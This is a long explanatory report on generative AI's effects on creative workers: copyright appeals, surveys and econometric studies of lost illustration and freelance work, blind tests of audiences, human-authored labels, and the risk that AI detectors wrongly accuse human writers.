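In the United States, a decision by Stein would probably be appealed to the federal appeals court in New York, and both sides will have to address that court's 2015 ruling on Google's book scanning. If that court disagreed with others about market dilution, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take up the question. Congress could also settle it by passing a law. In the EU, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on the 2019 exception, and a Hungarian court sent it questions about generative AI in 2025.

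Even a Supreme Court ruling might not settle the question for every model. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, so a court could approve a model that summarises legal documents and reject one that writes romance novels. It could also allow training on purchased books but forbid it on pirated ones.

Judges can decide whether a developer infringed a copyright, but not whether it treated people fairly. If Stein rules for OpenAI, a novelist may still reasonably believe that the company owes her something for the work it learned from. If he rules for the publishers, his decision won't show that readers are better off with fewer or more expensive AI models. A victory for copyright owners also might not help the people who made the works, since many of them don't own the rights.

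## Have creative workers lost work to generative AI?

Many creative workers have lost work to generative AI, but nobody has reliably measured how much. In surveys by professional bodies, the share of respondents who report losses ranges from about one in eight to more than half. Economists who track what people post, sell or earn have found effects ranging from none that is clear to a one-fifth drop in the number of jobs on offer. The size of the losses also matters in court, because a judge who accepts market dilution as a harm will want evidence of lost sales.

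### What the professional bodies found

Two British trade associations asked people whether they had lost work to AI, while two Japanese surveys measured whether AI had reduced respondents' income. The income question is a stricter test, because an illustrator who loses one job and soon finds another may not lose any income. The figures below come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

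| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, UK, 2026 | 549 | Unknown | 46% had lost work because a client chose AI |
| Association of Photographers, UK, 2026 | About 600 | 20% | 58% had lost commissioned work to AI |
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 | Unknown | 12% had lost at least a tenth of their income to AI in a year |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, Japan, March and April 2026 | About 300 | Unknown | 22% had lost income to AI in a year |

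The share of illustrators who said they had lost work to generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2025 to 46 percent in 2026, but part of the rise may come from differences in who responded. The association's report drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people and 549 responses from 2026. In 2026, 60 percent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work, compared with 36 percent of the rest. These figures imply that roughly two in five respondents considered themselves marginalised, and a different proportion would have changed the total. The question also seems to cover losses at any time, so the figure would tend to rise even if clients were replacing illustrators no faster than before.

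The Association of Illustrators' survey was open to anyone with the link. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the association listed harms such as reduced fees and style imitation, asked people to share the survey, and said it would use the data for campaigning. It also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes answering.

The survey is more useful for showing how jobs have changed. Clients had sent AI images to 62 percent of respondents as part of a brief or mood board, and had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw one. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists were among those hired to refine AI art. About 31 percent of respondents had been pressured to accept lower fees, and 27 percent to deliver sooner. When a screenwriter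 rewrites an AI draft, Hollywood studios must pay them as the first writer, but freelance illustrators have no contract with this kind of protection.

Among respondents who could estimate the value of the work they had lost to AI, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over twelve months, 40 percent at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median estimate was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, which is a serious loss for someone on a modest income but would rarely force them to give up their career.

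More than half of all respondents had earned less from illustration than in the previous year, and 22 percent had lost over half of their illustration income. But the association warned against blaming AI alone, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years. Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* quotes an anonymous illustrator whose inquiries had been dwindling for months, and who likewise mentioned lower-paying clients and fast-moving trends as well as AI.

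The Freelance League of Japan's survey had by far the most respondents, but an open survey can be unrepresentative however many people answer it. Although 88.6 percent saw generative AI as a threat to their livelihood, only 12 percent reported losing a tenth or more of their income to it. The 12 percent figure would probably be higher if respondents had blamed AI for every bad month.

In the Nikkei survey, 9 percent of respondents said AI had increased their income and 49 percent reported no change. A fifth of those who had lost income, only about 13 people, said their sales had at least halved. The most common explanation for a loss, given by 40 percent, was that companies had replaced commissions with AI. One illustrator said companies were now generating generic icons and simple designs themselves. Another 24 percent blamed competitors who used AI.

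### The photographers who did not reply

The Association of Photographers has about 3,000 members. About 600 answered its 2026 survey, and 58 percent of them (348 people) had lost commissioned work. The share across the whole membership may be lower, because members chose whether to answer, and a photographer who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to do so than one who is busy with work. If the association had picked 600 members at random and all of them had replied, the true figure would probably be within four percentage points of 58 percent.

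The result for all members depends on the 2,400 who said nothing. If q is the share of them who lost work, then

share of all members = 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × q.

| Share of the other 2,400 who lost work | Members who lost work | Share of all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 11.6% |
| 29%, half the respondents' rate | 1,044 | 34.8% |
| 58%, the same rate | 1,740 | 58.0% |
| All | 2,748 | 91.6% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the true figure falls between them. If the answers are honest, at least one member in nine has lost some work to AI.

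The association's figures on financial losses are much weaker. The average reported loss rose from £14,400 in the 2025 survey to £34,900 in 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", evidently a misprint for about £1.01 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29 people, so about 320 of the 348 photographers who had lost work apparently gave no usable figure. Among 29 people, one loss of £500,000 would add about £17,000 to the average, which is most of the increase since 2025.

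The respondents' incomes rose by 10 percent over the same year, which is hard to reconcile with heavy losses across the group. Videomaker reports a 65 percent fall in the number of commissioned images that members licensed, but the averages it gives fell from 10,500 to 4,800, a drop of 54 percent. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reported that the association released the results while lobbying for new laws with four other creators' organisations. The share of photographers who had lost work did not change between the two surveys, although the quoted average loss more than doubled.

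### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Economists try to avoid these problems by studying what people did instead of what they remember or choose to report. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined more than ten million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Because they used posts, their data didn't depend on who answered a questionnaire.

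On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which produced convincing anime pictures for as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had generated about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. The software could produce a good single picture, but it could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel.

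That difference let the researchers use comic artists as a comparison group. Both groups post on the same site and respond to the same seasons and crazes, but illustrators faced much more competition from AI. Suppose illustrators' uploads fell from 100 to 81 a month while comic artists' uploads fell from 100 to 90 (invented figures). Something other than AI may explain the drop that both groups shared. Dividing 0.81 by 0.90 gives 0.90, so the estimated effect of AI is a 10 percent fall, not 19 percent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

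Kim and colleagues applied it to about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected uploads) = a + m + β × D.

Here a is the creator's usual level, and m is the effect of that month on the franchise they mostly draw, such as Pokémon. D is 1 for an illustrator after the launch and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.107, which means that illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists' (e^−0.107 ≈ 0.899). The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before October 2022, which makes it more believable that AI caused the gap.

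Viewers' attention fell further, with bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures, dropping by about 30 percent per human-made illustration relative to comics. This drop is the study's closest evidence of lost income, because many Pixiv artists use free pictures to attract people who then pay for a subscription or request a drawing. Bookmarks also fell more steeply for franchises that AI users had flooded with pictures. Uploads showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance.

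Fewer than 0.5 percent of established illustrators switched to posting mostly AI pictures. Newcomers made about 90 percent of the AI content and posted about 15 works a month each, while established illustrators posted between one and two. The illustrators most exposed to this competition used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, and drew characters from more franchises. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add *Naruto*, so that a surge in AI pictures in one area would do less damage.

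The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, but the less active half increased theirs by 7 percent. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches. An earlier analysis of the site, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), concluded that AI could not compete with top artists but might draw viewers away from everyone else. Both could be right, since amateurs can post more and still receive less attention.

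The study gives stronger evidence of a fall in uploads among illustrators as a whole than of a larger fall among professionals. The estimated fall was 14.3 percent for commercial illustrators, those who mostly linked to shops or paid subscriptions, and 9.4 percent for others. But the larger figure comes from comparing them with commercial comic artists, who increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists after the launch. Compared with non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators cut their uploads by only about 4 percent.

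Artists may also post less for reasons other than losing work. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced its own image generator and, by default, made its users' art available for training. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) estimates, from a comparison with craft artists, that digital artists then published 21 percent fewer works than they otherwise would have. As the title suggests, some of them may have been protecting their pictures rather than losing customers. The same motive could explain part of the fall in posts on Pixiv, but not the fall in bookmarks.

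### Freelance sites and picture markets

Freelance job sites provide more direct evidence, because a posted job is an offer of paid work. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared jobs that AI could easily do with jobs that needed more manual work, such as video and audio services. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison jobs. Postings for image creation fell by 17 percent after new image generators appeared. Postings would also fall if clients who still wanted to hire people stopped using the site, though that should have affected the comparison jobs too.

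Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on the job site Upwork. Compared with freelancers in less affected trades, those in the most affected writing trades won 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less after ChatGPT's release. The larger fall in earnings suggests that they also earned less per job. Freelancers with good reputations lost work and income too.

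On China's leading site for commissioning art, the leak of an image generator made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other kinds. Average prices for anime pictures fell by 64 percent relative to other genres, while the number of orders rose by 121 percent. Customers gained, but an illustrator who kept the same number of customers at the new price would have lost almost two thirds of her income. She would have needed nearly three times as many orders to earn what she did before. Someone who used AI to fill those orders quickly could have earned more than before.

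Sellers of ready-made pictures also face competition from AI. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared the number, variety, quality and sales of images on a marketplace before and after it allowed labelled AI images. It concluded that AI images can crowd out others, and that small niche markets are especially at risk. Buyers may find better or cheaper pictures, so a marketplace can grow while its established photographers and illustrators sell less.

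### Pay and employment statistics

National statistics show less damage. The economist Christos Makridis wrote for Gallup that early data "do not show a collapse in artistic work". He compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with, using employers' payroll records, household surveys and a repeated survey of the same workers. If AI were wiping out artistic work, occupations where it could do or help with more tasks should have fallen behind the others after late 2022.

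The estimated effects on pay were mostly close to zero, and a few were slightly positive. The results for employment were less clear, with some signs of weaker growth in exposed occupations. Working hours changed more noticeably than pay, possibly because people spent more time revising and experimenting without earning more. This happened to a Chinese illustrator whose clients asked for extra revisions because she worked faster.

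This analysis is good evidence against a general collapse, but it could miss heavy losses among illustrators. Its measure of exposure covers language models, not image generators. Payroll records also leave out freelancers, and household surveys, which include them, may contain few people in any one artistic trade.

Average earnings can rise because low earners have left the group being measured. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but shrinking for part-timers, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. If five full-time illustrators earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, and the two lowest earners go part-time, the full-time median rises from £30,000 to £40,000 without anyone getting a pay rise.

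Job advertisements also miss lost freelance work. Adobe found that American postings for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart, but when a magazine stops commissioning freelance illustrations, the number of postings doesn't fall, because the work was never a vacancy.

### Why the figures differ

The surveys and the economic studies conflict less than they seem to, because a large share of people can each lose a small share of their work. Suppose 100 illustrators each complete 20 commissions a year, and 46 of them lose one commission to AI. In a survey, 46 percent would say they had lost work, but total commissions would fall from 2,000 to 1,954, or 2.3 percent. If each of the 46 had lost ten commissions, the survey result would be the same but the total would fall by 23 percent.

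Counting jobs also misses losses in the jobs that remain. A client who once paid £600 for an original picture might now pay £300 for someone to redraw an AI image. The illustrator still has a commission, but for half the fee and probably with much less enjoyment. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) quotes the Association of Illustrators' report as saying that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". Lower fees and shorter deadlines affected fewer respondents than lost commissions did, but they may affect every job those respondents do.

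Surveys can overstate or understate how much work artists have lost to AI. An illustrator may blame AI when a client has run out of money, or may never hear about a job that a client gave to an image generator. Difference-in-differences studies are also biased, because they measure only the gap between groups. If NovelAI also reduced comic artists' uploads, Kim and colleagues underestimated its effect on illustrators.

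The studies also cover an earlier period than the British surveys, which describe 2025 and 2026. The Pixiv data end in March 2023, and the freelance studies cover roughly the first year of widely available generative AI. Image generators have since become far better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists would no longer be as convenient a comparison group. Early studies can show that AI displaced some work, but they can't put an upper limit on later losses.

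### Which trades have lost most

The evidence is strongest for freelance illustrators, because studies using different methods found consistent results. Illustrators report lost commissions in surveys, job sites recorded fewer requests for images, and viewers on Pixiv gave less attention to human-made illustrations. The evidence is also strong for freelancers who write routine commercial text, because job postings for that work and their earnings fell after ChatGPT's release.

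Generative AI may have hurt translators even more than illustrators, though there is less evidence about them. In the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, a third of translators said they had lost work to it, compared with a quarter of illustrators, according to WritersServices. Such surveys are more reliable for comparing trades than for measuring losses in any one trade, because people in each trade answer the same questions from the same organisation.

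The evidence that commissioned photographers have lost work to generative AI comes largely from surveys that most photographers did not answer. The evidence is even weaker for novelists and songwriters who live on royalties, because they would lose income when readers and listeners chose something else, and no client would tell them this had happened. Staff designers may see changes in their duties or in hiring long before their pay falls.

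The Association of Photographers could get a more reliable result by choosing 300 members at random and contacting them until 80 percent had answered. Non-respondents could then change the result by at most 20 percentage points, plus a few for sampling error, compared with 80 points now. The survey should also ask how many commissions each person completed and what they were paid, to distinguish photographers who lost one job from those who lost their careers.

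Researchers could measure the total loss more accurately with tax records. Several years of records would show whether self-employed illustrators' incomes fell faster than those of similar freelancers and how many left the trade, if the tax authority recorded occupations in enough detail. The records would not show the cause, so researchers would also need invoices from agencies and publishers, including the fee, the deadline and whether the brief contained an AI image, and a count of the pictures those clients generated instead of commissioning. The clients already have much of this information but have little reason to publish it.

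## Can audiences tell, and do they care?

Many creative workers hope that audiences will value human work and keep paying for it, even when AI can produce something similar for less. For that to happen, people would have to be able to recognise human work or trust a label on it, and their preference for it would have to be strong enough to change what they buy.

### Blind tests of pictures, poems and songs

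In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures and asked which ones people had made. Image generators had produced 26, and the other 24 were admired works by human artists, the oldest from the fifteenth century. The median score among 11,123 participants was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. People who make AI art had submitted the generated pictures, so the test measured whether readers could recognise skilled AI art rather than typical slop. The blog's readers are not representative of the public, and image generators have improved since.

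*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people tend to think a human made whatever they like best. Participants judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, but other participants judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favourite. In every opinion group, at least a third of participants chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. The order of the questions may explain part of this tendency, because participants named a favourite last and could have chosen among pictures they already thought were human-made. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a poetry experiment in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it.

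In a related experiment by the same researchers, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people correctly judged whether a poem was AI-generated only 46.6 percent of the time. Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that a score below 50 percent suggests people noticed a difference between the poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people judged AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, and training raised accuracy on other texts only to about 55 percent. People who used language models every day for their own writing were much more accurate. Practice and patience also seem to matter in a web test described in *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, where accuracy rose from 55 to 75 percent as people spent longer reading. The players chose to take part, so they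 were probably more interested in the subject than most readers.

The choice of examples can also decide the result. For a New York Times quiz in March 2026, an AI model selected the human passages and then wrote its own versions. The blogger mleddy objected in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human passages were not especially good.

The best-known music test has the same weakness. The streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to play three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries that October, and reported that 97 percent couldn't tell AI music from human music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock. Two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

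If passing meant getting all three tracks right, someone who guessed by tossing a coin would fail 87.5 percent of the time. The participants did worse than that, so these clips probably misled them. Three rock clips can't show how well people recognise AI music in general. Deezer also promotes itself as the service that detects and tags AI tracks, so a finding that listeners can't do this themselves is good for its business.

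### Trained writers against tuned models

The results of a more careful experiment should worry novelists. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with MFA training and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

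The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

| Readers | Question | Chose AI when models had only instructions | Chose AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Closer style | 29% | 74% |
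| Other readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers | Closer style | 51% | 80% |

The study mainly reports odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic. For other readers' judgements of fine-tuned writing, the odds ratio was 5.42, but that doesn't mean they chose AI five times as often. The study divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, the result is

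odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

A probability of 70 percent gives a ratio of about 5.4. The percentages in the table's first column of results come from applying this formula in reverse to the published ratios.

MFA-trained readers strongly preferred human writing to the output of models given only instructions, while other readers slightly preferred the AI's prose. Editors and novelists may therefore be wrong to assume that the public will notice the flaws they see. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had put trained readers off. For a typical author, fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $81.

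A 450-word passage is much easier to sustain than a novel, though. The human writers were also imitating another author, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. A novelist writing in her own voice might do better. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better, even without fine-tuning.

### What a label does to the same work

People tend to rate a work lower when they believe AI made it. Researchers test this by showing everyone the same work and randomly varying what they say about its author. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 such experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Justin Berg and two colleagues used poems and stories written by ChatGPT, and found that telling readers this lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average.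 A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. The researchers also made the AI seem more human and presented the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the effect.

The effect on pictures is similar. In *Where does the bias begin?*, artworks labelled as AI-generated scored an average of 5.03 for liking, about 5 percent below the 5.29 for those labelled as human-created. The gap was wider among participants who received no help interpreting the works, at 4.77 against 5.17.

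*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Its 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude, presented with a human author's name, an AI label or no named author. The stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human name and 4.52 with an AI label. That 4 percent gap is close to the one Berg found, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. Stories with no named author scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain if only an AI label lowers ratings.

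The label had a much larger effect on how hard readers thought the author had worked. They estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it had a human name on it, and 6 minutes when the same story was labelled AI. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more. This supports the claim of artists who refuse AI that part of a work's value lies in how it was made, though it also suggests that a false account of how it was made would increase readers' enjoyment just as much.

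A penalty of about 5 percent gives creative workers little protection. If a commissioned cover costs £600 and an AI-generated one costs almost nothing, many publishers would accept a cover that readers liked slightly less.

### Whether dislike affects sales

Purchases are a better test than ratings of whether readers care, because buyers have to spend money. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, and matched them to Amazon sales. The detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20 percent of the books. These books accounted for 12.1 percent of sales up to 90 days after release, and on average they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text.

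AI-written novels' share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so the study shows that many people buy AI-written novels when they aren't told, but it can't show whether a label would have put them off.

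The study also provides the kind of evidence that the authors suing Meta lacked for their market dilution claim. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres even for books with no AI text, and their revenue fell most in the genres where AI was most common. AI books were not randomly distributed across genres, so other changes in those genres could explain part of the fall.

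Readers' suspicions don't always show up in a book's rating. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 percent accused the book of being AI-generated. The rate was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI and 5.7 percent for gardening books. Half the critical reviews of one book made the accusation, yet it had 4.1 stars. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic.

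Deezer's streaming figures are weak evidence that listeners avoid AI music, because the service keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations, so listeners had fewer chances to hear them. Deezer reported that AI-generated tracks made up 34 percent of daily uploads but only about 0.5 percent of streams, and that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent.

### A Chinese film that failed

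On 23 October 2026 the science-fiction thriller *Sanxingdui: Future Past* became the first fully AI-generated feature film to open in Chinese cinemas. By the following Monday it had taken about $180,000, or 12 percent of its $1.5 million budget, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film, told Ganglani that the public is highly sceptical of AI in major features.

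One film is poor evidence for that, though it may be true. Human-made films also fail, and nobody released the same film without the AI publicity, so its failure could be due to the story, the marketing or the price. A woman at a free preview told AFP that she wouldn't have paid to see a film of that quality, but probably would if AI could match *Avatar* (*China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026)).

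Chinese viewers watch a lot of AI video. At least 120,000 microdramas, short serials made for phones, came out in the first quarter of 2026, and AI generated more than 95 percent of them. Such dramas drew more than 200 billion views on the video app Douyin in September. Those figures don't show that audiences prefer AI, because viewers who want a new microdrama have few human-made ones to choose from.

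### Human-made labels

Readers who want to boycott AI-written novels have to know which ones they are. In January 2025 the Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark to help them. An author registers a book, declares that a person wrote the text, and signs an agreement to use the mark, which is the Guild's trademark. Authors can still use a spelling or grammar checker. Readers can look up registered titles in a public database.

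The Guild doesn't test the manuscript, so the mark depends on the author's word, backed by the Guild's power to act against misuse. Creators who use another label, the Not By AI badge, estimate for themselves whether people made at least 90 percent of the work. Such promises probably deter someone who is unsure what the rules allow, but not someone who is already willing to deceive a publisher. If the marks became common, honest authors who never registered might look suspicious.

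Several companies sell tools, including Workings and Blindproof, that record an author's typing and revisions to try to prove that a person wrote the text, according to WIRED reporting relayed by 凤凰网. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, notes that someone could retype an AI-generated chapter word for word or have a program do the typing. The tools also miss a lot of real writing, since novelists move between documents and record ideas on their phones. The Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to prove they didn't use AI.

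### The Tor cover

No-AI clauses, in which one party to a contract promises not to use generative AI, have the same weakness. The married couple who write fantasy as Ilona Andrews had one in their contract with the publisher Tor for *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, and Tor had another in its contracts with artists. When Tor revealed the cover, readers suspected that parts of it were AI-generated, and the couple asked for proof that a person had made it.

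On 20 November 2026 Tor announced that the cover art did involve generative AI, which neither the publisher nor the authors had known. It withdrew the design, apologised and took responsibility for the failure of its review process. In *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover*, Andrews (2026) thanked two artists, Markova and Zakuga Art, whose Instagram comments had alerted them, and told readers, "This would not have been caught without your help."

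Before the reveal, the artist had supplied a sketch that looked normal to both the authors and Tor's art department. A no-AI clause may let a publisher refuse payment or claim compensation, but only if someone notices the breach. In this case, it took people who make pictures themselves to notice it. Similarly, heavy users of language models are better than most readers at recognising AI text.

The authors now plan to ask for the project files behind every picture they commission. "We can no longer vet the artist," they wrote. "We have to vet every individual painting." The files can show how a painting developed, though a determined cheat could fake these by dividing a generated image into layers. Honest illustrators would have to do extra work to satisfy buyers who no longer trust them.

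### Accusations against authors in 2026

Readers were right about the Tor cover, but accusations against writers have been harder to settle. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew it in Britain. The AI detector Pangram had estimated that AI generated about 78 percent of the text. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, calls it the first commercially published novel to be cancelled over AI allegations. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI and said an editor had used it to revise an earlier, self-published version. If that is true, readers were wrong to accuse her of using AI, even if Pangram's estimate is correct.

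In May a writer named Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Within days, people on Bluesky alleged that AI had written the winning story, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

Two months later Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal with Macmillan's Minotaur Books. The deal was worth $2.4 million after an auction among 14 bidders, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade's agents withdrew the first novel on 29 July because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI, and they indicated that parts of his account had changed. "The accusations are wrong, and I am completely innocent," he said in a statement quoted in Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026). He offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence.

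Nobody publicly established that AI had written Falade's novel. But publishers have a commercial reason to avoid manuscripts that AI may have written, because American copyright doesn't protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship. A publisher that paid $2.4 million for such a book might be unable to stop others from copying it.

A dispute over AI use doesn't necessarily end when the writer is cleared. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing and was then accused of using AI. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that he was cleared, but that his case has raised questions about racial bias and the reliability of AI detectors. The novelist Andrea Bartz, one of the lead plaintiffs against Anthropic, told WIRED that anyone can accuse anyone, and that an accusation can do harm even without solid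 evidence.

Publishers can't stop checking for AI-made submissions, though. IFWG Publishing, a small publisher of speculative fiction, complains in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) that such submissions are increasing and "waste our precious time".

### How an accurate detector accuses innocent writers

Detectors have become good at recognising ordinary AI text. In a 2025 blind test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram caught 97 percent of the passages from models given only instructions and wrongly flagged none of the human ones, but it caught just 3 percent of the passages from fine-tuned models. By December 2026, general-purpose models could identify AI text about as well as Pangram, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

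A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If it clears all n human texts in the test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 texts.

The effect of a 1 percent error rate depends on how many people cheat. Suppose a competition receives 10,000 stories and the organisers use a detector that catches 97 percent of AI stories and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones.

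| AI stories entered | AI stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Share of flagged writers who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 97 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 90 | 8% |

If 100 entrants cheat, the detector accuses 99 honest writers along with 97 cheats. In general, if c is the share of entrants who cheat, s the share of AI stories the detector catches and f the share of human stories it wrongly flags, then

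share of accused who are innocent = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + sc].

Skilled cheating makes this worse. If all 100 cheats used fine-tuned models, the detector might catch three of them and still flag 99 honest writers, so 97 percent of the accused would be innocent. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would do much better. With 100 ordinary cheats, only about 9 percent of the accused would be innocent. Adding a second detector helps less than it might seem to, because both may wrongly flag the same human style.

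The same flag is therefore stronger evidence in a market full of AI books than in a competition where few people cheat. In either case, it could justify asking for drafts and talking to the writer, but it isn't proof that they used AI.

### Who gets accused

Some critics believe that writers of colour are accused of using AI more often. In *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) argues that publishing executives urge everyone to adopt AI, but that people demand proof of human work when Black writers succeed. Falade, Nazir and Kundizeza have connections to Nigeria, the Caribbean and Zimbabwe, which makes the critics' claim plausible. But a few well-known cases can't show how often people accuse white writers who win similar prizes or deals.

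Bias could come from readers, who may be quicker to suspect some writers, or from detectors, which may make more mistakes about those writers' prose. Early evidence of bias in detectors came in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. Those tools tended to treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. The finding may not apply to newer detectors, which work differently, or to prize-winning stories by people who have always written in English, which are very unlike exam essays.

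Tuhin Chakrabarty, who worked on both the blind test and the study of Amazon sales, questions the charge of racism in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026). Researchers could test detectors for bias by running them on stories that writers from many countries published before ChatGPT existed, since any story they flagged as AI-written would be a mistake. Testing readers for bias would require a record of which writers were accused and which won comparable prizes without being accused.

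Newcomers are at a disadvantage even if AI detectors are fair. An established novelist can point to books in the same style from before 2022, but a debut author has no such evidence. Models can sometimes identify the author of an unsigned text, but they have more trouble with little-known writers. New writers may therefore have to keep more careful records than established ones.

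## What surveys show about AI's promised benefits to society

More Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. Every major random-sample poll of US adults in 2026 found this, but pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost six to one in one poll and only about four to three in another. Much of that difference comes from how the questions were worded. Americans are far more hopeful about some promised benefits, especially medical research, than about AI as a whole.

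### The main polls of 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability surveys, which sample people at random from the population so that the sampling error can be calculated. It leaves out volunteer panels because their results can be badly wrong. Anyone may join such a panel, and its members may differ from the population in unknown ways. In one volunteer poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

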